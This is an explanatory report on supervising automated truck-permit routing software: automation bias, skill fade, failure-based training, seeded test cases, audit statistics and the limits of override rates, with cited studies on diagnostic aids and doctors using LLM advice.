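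The software's rules vary between states. Where a bridge's clearance differs by lane, some systems use the lowest figure and others do not auto-issue the permit, according to *Best Practices in Permitting of Oversize and Overweight Vehicles* (Schaefer and Todd, Federal Highway Administration, 2018). Automatic approval of a route under such a bridge could therefore be normal in one state and a sign of a fault in another.

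The supervisor must also know how old the data is and what it leaves out. A National Academies literature review lists better information about physical restrictions along routes as one of the improvements that permits need. The Federal Highway Administration recommends a map that includes local roads, toll roads and private ports, so supervisors should know which of these their map lacks. They should also know how long a report of new asphalt takes to reach the database.

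People may also need to learn how to supervise. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks. Groups also proposed concentrating on tests where they expected the system to do worse, such as those with zero marks, full marks or unusual answers. A permit supervisor who likewise replans every route will run out of time, and would do better to start with odd axle layouts and routes with only an inch of clearance.

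### What permit offices publish about training

Training for escort drivers is much easier to find than training for permit staff. The Federal Highway Administration's review has two chapters on training and certifying escort drivers, but no chapter title mentions permit staff. A national standard for permit staff is hard to find, though states may train their own in unpublished courses.

Procedure manuals such as those of Texas and Massachusetts fill part of the gap. But the Texas instruction to check doubtful bridge records helps only officers who can recognise a doubtful record. In Massachusetts, the engineers who analyse superloads are licensed to do bridge calculations, but their licence does not cover supervising software.

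### Whether skills fade

Bainbridge worried that operators would lose skills they no longer used and that their successors would never acquire them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who used AI for long periods became less vigilant and worse at recognising abnormalities. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report that laboratory participants had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated version of an aid. Their two experiments are evidence of a short-term effect and cannot show what happens to a permit officer over ten years.

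People can also pick up the software's mistakes and repeat them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which a biased AI system helped participants classify images of tissue. The participants kept making the system's errors after it stopped helping, although the task was easy enough to do well alone. A permit officer who has seen the software approve loads over the same weak bridge for years might also approve them by hand.

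Skill loss may be smaller in a permit office. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an AI agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Reviewing a referred permit is more like using a search engine, because the reviewer gets a proposed route and can take a day to judge it. Experienced staff may improve at superloads once ordinary permits no longer fill their day. New recruits are worse off, because they no longer get the easy cases their colleagues learned from. None of these studies measured the skills of permit staff before and after automation, so the size of the loss is unknown.

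The usual remedy is regular manual work, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend but did not test. A reviewer could plan two routine routes a week by hand, using old applications so that no carrier has to wait. At 45 minutes per route, this would take about 75 hours a year, or 4 percent of a 1,700-hour working year. Recruits would need much more manual practice.

Checking staff's exercise results only against the software's route would teach them to copy the software, including its errors. For at least some exercises, the correct answer should come from an engineer or a new measurement of the road.

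### Practising on the software's failures

Letting people experience a software failure seems to work better than warning them that software can fail. Researchers in Berlin tested this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could open the raw readings to check whether the aid was right.

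Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid. Some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that they did not check the system any more often while the aid reported no fault.

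Bahner and colleagues then tested training with missed faults instead of wrong diagnoses. They used results from 23 engineering students, who learned to find faults by hand on one day and worked with the aid on another. All the students were warned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected.

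The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Result | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

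The groups were very small, and the figures for the first fault the aid missed are consistent with 8 people out of 10 in one group and 2 out of 11 in the other, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The group that had only been warned caught up as soon as the aid had missed one fault during the test.

The training did not help participants reject the wrong diagnosis at the end. Overall, 74 percent followed it, split almost equally between the groups. So the training reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission. A permit officer who has practised finding closed roads that are missing from the software's records may still approve a route that the software wrongly marks as clear, so training should include both kinds of error.

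Practice with wrong diagnoses does seem to help people reject later ones. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a similar task in which the aid's final diagnosis was wrong. Of the 44 students who had also met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 2 (4.5 percent) followed the final one, compared with 9 (20.4 percent) of the other 44. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, Fisher's exact test). Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times before the final failure made no clear difference.

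Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. Most of these 5 seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Before deciding, permit staff could write down what the records imply, such as "three inches of new asphalt leaves one inch of clearance", because teaching them which records to open would not prevent this mistake.

However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people made the errors even after the most successful training. But they suggest that a permit office can reduce the errors with training. The participants were students tested within hours of encountering a failure, so the office would have to find out for itself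 how often to repeat the training.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent trials mostly involve doctors and AI chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

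Trained doctors in the trial still followed bad advice. This doesn't show that the training failed, because the trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

A warning about a specific case may help more than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained doctors judged six cases, again with errors in three. Some saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, and a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation that the researchers derived from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Permit software could show a red light wherever crews have resurfaced the road since the last clearance measurement. That would help only if somebody had recorded the resurfacing, and reviewers might trust a green light too much.

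The wording of a warning also matters. In an experiment with 175 students, Vicente and Matute told some that an AI system was wrong 20 percent of the time and others that it was right 80 percent of the time. The first group followed fewer wrong suggestions. In a later experiment, people who received a warning still made more mistakes with the AI's help than people who worked alone. A permit office could therefore tell staff that 2 of the last 100 clearances it measured were wrong, instead of calling the database 98 percent accurate, but it should not use the message as a substitute for checks.

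Teaching people about a system's typical errors can backfire. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), such teaching made people better at predicting a language model's failures on questions from 10 subjects, but worse on questions from 4. Permit reviewers taught to distrust old clearance records might then trust new ones too readily.

Experience gives some protection against wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers. This is a good reason to give difficult permits to experienced staff, but those staff should still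 be tested, because the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

### Workload, time pressure and accountability

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In a permit office, the competing task is usually answering carriers' phone calls. A reviewer who does this while checking a superload is in much the same position as the students in Berlin, who had to log readings and respond to signals while supervising the aid. The office could assign one person to the phones for the morning so that the others can review without interruption.

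*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on monitoring automation, reports that people become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks and rotation between tasks. Both are easier to arrange for permit supervisors than for pilots, because a permit application can wait.

Making each check easier also reduces the workload. People defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. If confirming a clearance means searching three databases and phoning a depot, a busy reviewer is likely to accept the displayed figure unchecked. Putting the latest measurement, resurfacing record and strike report on one page could improve checking more than another training day, though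 this needs testing with permit staff.

Heavy automation can also leave too few reviewers. If Illinois staff handle around 1,700 permits a year and spend 45 minutes on each, the work takes 1,275 hours, or three quarters of one full-time job. A single reviewer would have nobody to give a second opinion or cover holidays. If three people share the work, each sees only two or three cases a day. Sharing is still probably better, because they can spend the remaining time on manual practice, audits and correcting the data.

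Some accountability measures mostly produce paperwork. In the Berlin experiments, all participants were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, yet 80 percent of those who had only this warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. A form on which reviewers confirm that they know about automation bias repeats much the same warning and adds only a signature. A "clearances checked" box is no better, since a reviewer can tick it without checking the clearances.

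The office can hold reviewers responsible for being right only if it knows when they are right. It could show each reviewer the faults they missed and the sound routes they refused. If it penalised only missed faults, reviewers would be safest refusing every doubtful route. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and choosing overseers who gain nothing from an approval. These proposals are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues report no test of them.

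### Seeded cases and the airport precedent

In 2015, GAO found that states knew too little about how well their various permitting practices worked, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported. State officials did tell the Federal Highway Administration that permits had become more accurate after automation. Seeded cases would provide some evidence of how well reviewers perform.

Airport baggage screening is the best-known working example of testing staff with planted cases. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was a test; if not, it reports the miss. This gives the airport a record of each screener's performance during ordinary work and gives screeners regular practice at finding rare threats.

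The method has limits even at airports. Projecting an image of a gun onto the screen tests whether the screener recognises it, but not whether a colleague would then search the bag properly. Screeners may learn to recognise the stock pictures. They also see far more projected threats than real ones, which probably keeps them more alert than real threats alone would.

Permit reviewers are harder to test than baggage screeners, who judge a bag in seconds and see many in a shift. A reviewer may handle a few applications a day and need a phone call to settle one. Medicine is a closer match. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers gave clinicians in a simulated hospital setting some deliberately unsafe recommendations from an AI tool and measured whether the clinicians rejected the advice or asked for senior help. When a permit office tests reviewers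 with unsafe applications, it should likewise count a call to a bridge engineer as catching the error.

Someone outside the review team should write the seeded cases, using faults from past permits and bridge strikes. Each case needs a believable carrier and load, and a block that prevents the system from issuing a usable permit for it. The evidence of the fault must be somewhere the reviewer could reasonably look, such as a maintenance email in the same file. The office should score wrong routes and unflagged hazards separately, because training that reduces one kind of error may leave the other unchanged.

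Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss test cases a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of doing the job well. Reviewers who fear for their jobs will look for signs that a case is fake.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded faults. Their catch rate in the test is 80 percent, but another 60 cases would probably give a different figure. With *n* cases and a measured rate *p*, the Wilson method gives a 95 percent interval of

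[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

If reviewers catch 48 of 60 test faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate is about 68 to 88 percent. The office can conclude that its reviewers catch most faults of this kind, but not that they meet an 80 percent target.

The same test is almost useless for ranking individuals. If six reviewers get ten cases each, the confidence interval for the catch rate of a reviewer who catches eight is about 49 to 94 percent. Dismissing or promoting someone on that evidence would depend largely on chance.

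An office needs far more cases to show that reviewers rarely miss a fault. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of no misses in *n* cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 300 cases. Reviewers would therefore have to catch all of about 300 seeded faults to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 percent. If they missed one, the office would need about 475 faults. In Illinois, 300 seeded cases a year would add about 18 percent to the 1,700 permits that staff handle.

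Even 60 seeded cases would greatly outnumber the real faults. If the software is wrong about two referred applications in 1,000, Illinois reviewers would encounter three or four real faults a year. Encountering one wrong recommendation seems to make people check later ones more carefully, so the seeded cases could improve the reviewers' work as well as measure it. But the measured catch rate would then apply only while the tests continued.

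### Second reviews and audits

Seeded cases contain only the faults that their author thought of. In a blind second review, the office has another reviewer check real applications without knowing what the first one decided. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults in a batch and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first also found. This suggests that the first reviewer catches 80 percent of faults. If so, those 12 faults are 80 percent of the total, and the batch contains about 15. Together the two reviewers found 14, so about one remains.

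This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If both rely on the same wrong clearance, neither finds the fault, and the estimate is too low. At two faults per 1,000 applications, the batch would also need about 7,500 applications to contain 15 faults, so most offices would have to collect results over several years or choose riskier cases.

An audit of auto-issued permits covers the applications that no reviewer saw. The auditor should measure the load and the tightest clearance, and record whether the error in each bad permit came from the carrier's declaration, the bridge data or the software's rules.

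Sampling risky permits more heavily reduces the number of audits needed, but the office must still sample the others. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 permits have warning signs such as small margins. The office audits 200 of these and finds 3 unsafe, then audits 100 of the other 9,000 and finds none. It can estimate that about 15 of the 1,000 are unsafe, but the unsafe rate among the 9,000 could still be nearly 3 percent, or about 265 permits. Most of the uncertainty is about the permits that looked safe, so the office should audit more of those next.

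### What an override rate can hide

An override rate is much cheaper to collect than any of this, but it cannot distinguish good software from inattentive reviewers. Imagine two offices that each review 10,000 applications and override 18, all of them correctly:

| | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Share caught | Bad routes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, attentive reviewers | 20 | 18 | 90% | 2 |
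| Poor software, inattentive reviewers | 180 | 18 | 10% | 162 |

Both report an override rate of 0.18 percent, although one approves 81 times as many bad routes.

A high override rate can also mislead. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time and overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. About two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the correct advice, so they had only a modest ability to tell the two apart.

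A trend in the disagreement rate is slightly more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who disagree less often as they get tired or as cases get harder. But a fall in the rate after a software upgrade could mean that the upgrade worked.

The rate becomes informative when an office combines it with its test results. Let *o* be the override rate, *f* the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of sound ones that they change. Then

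*o* = *c* × *f* + *r* × (1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (*o* − *r*) ÷ (*c* − *r*).

If reviewers override 1 percent of recommendations, catch 80 percent of seeded faults and change 0.5 percent of sound routes, the software is wrong about 0.63 percent of the time. Across the 68 to 88 percent interval for the catch rate, *c*, this estimate ranges only from about 0.57 to 0.74 percent. But if reviewers change 0.9 percent of sound routes instead of 0.5, it falls to about 0.13 percent. An office estimating its software's error rate should therefore have an engineer check whether the overridden routes were sound before it pays for more seeded cases.
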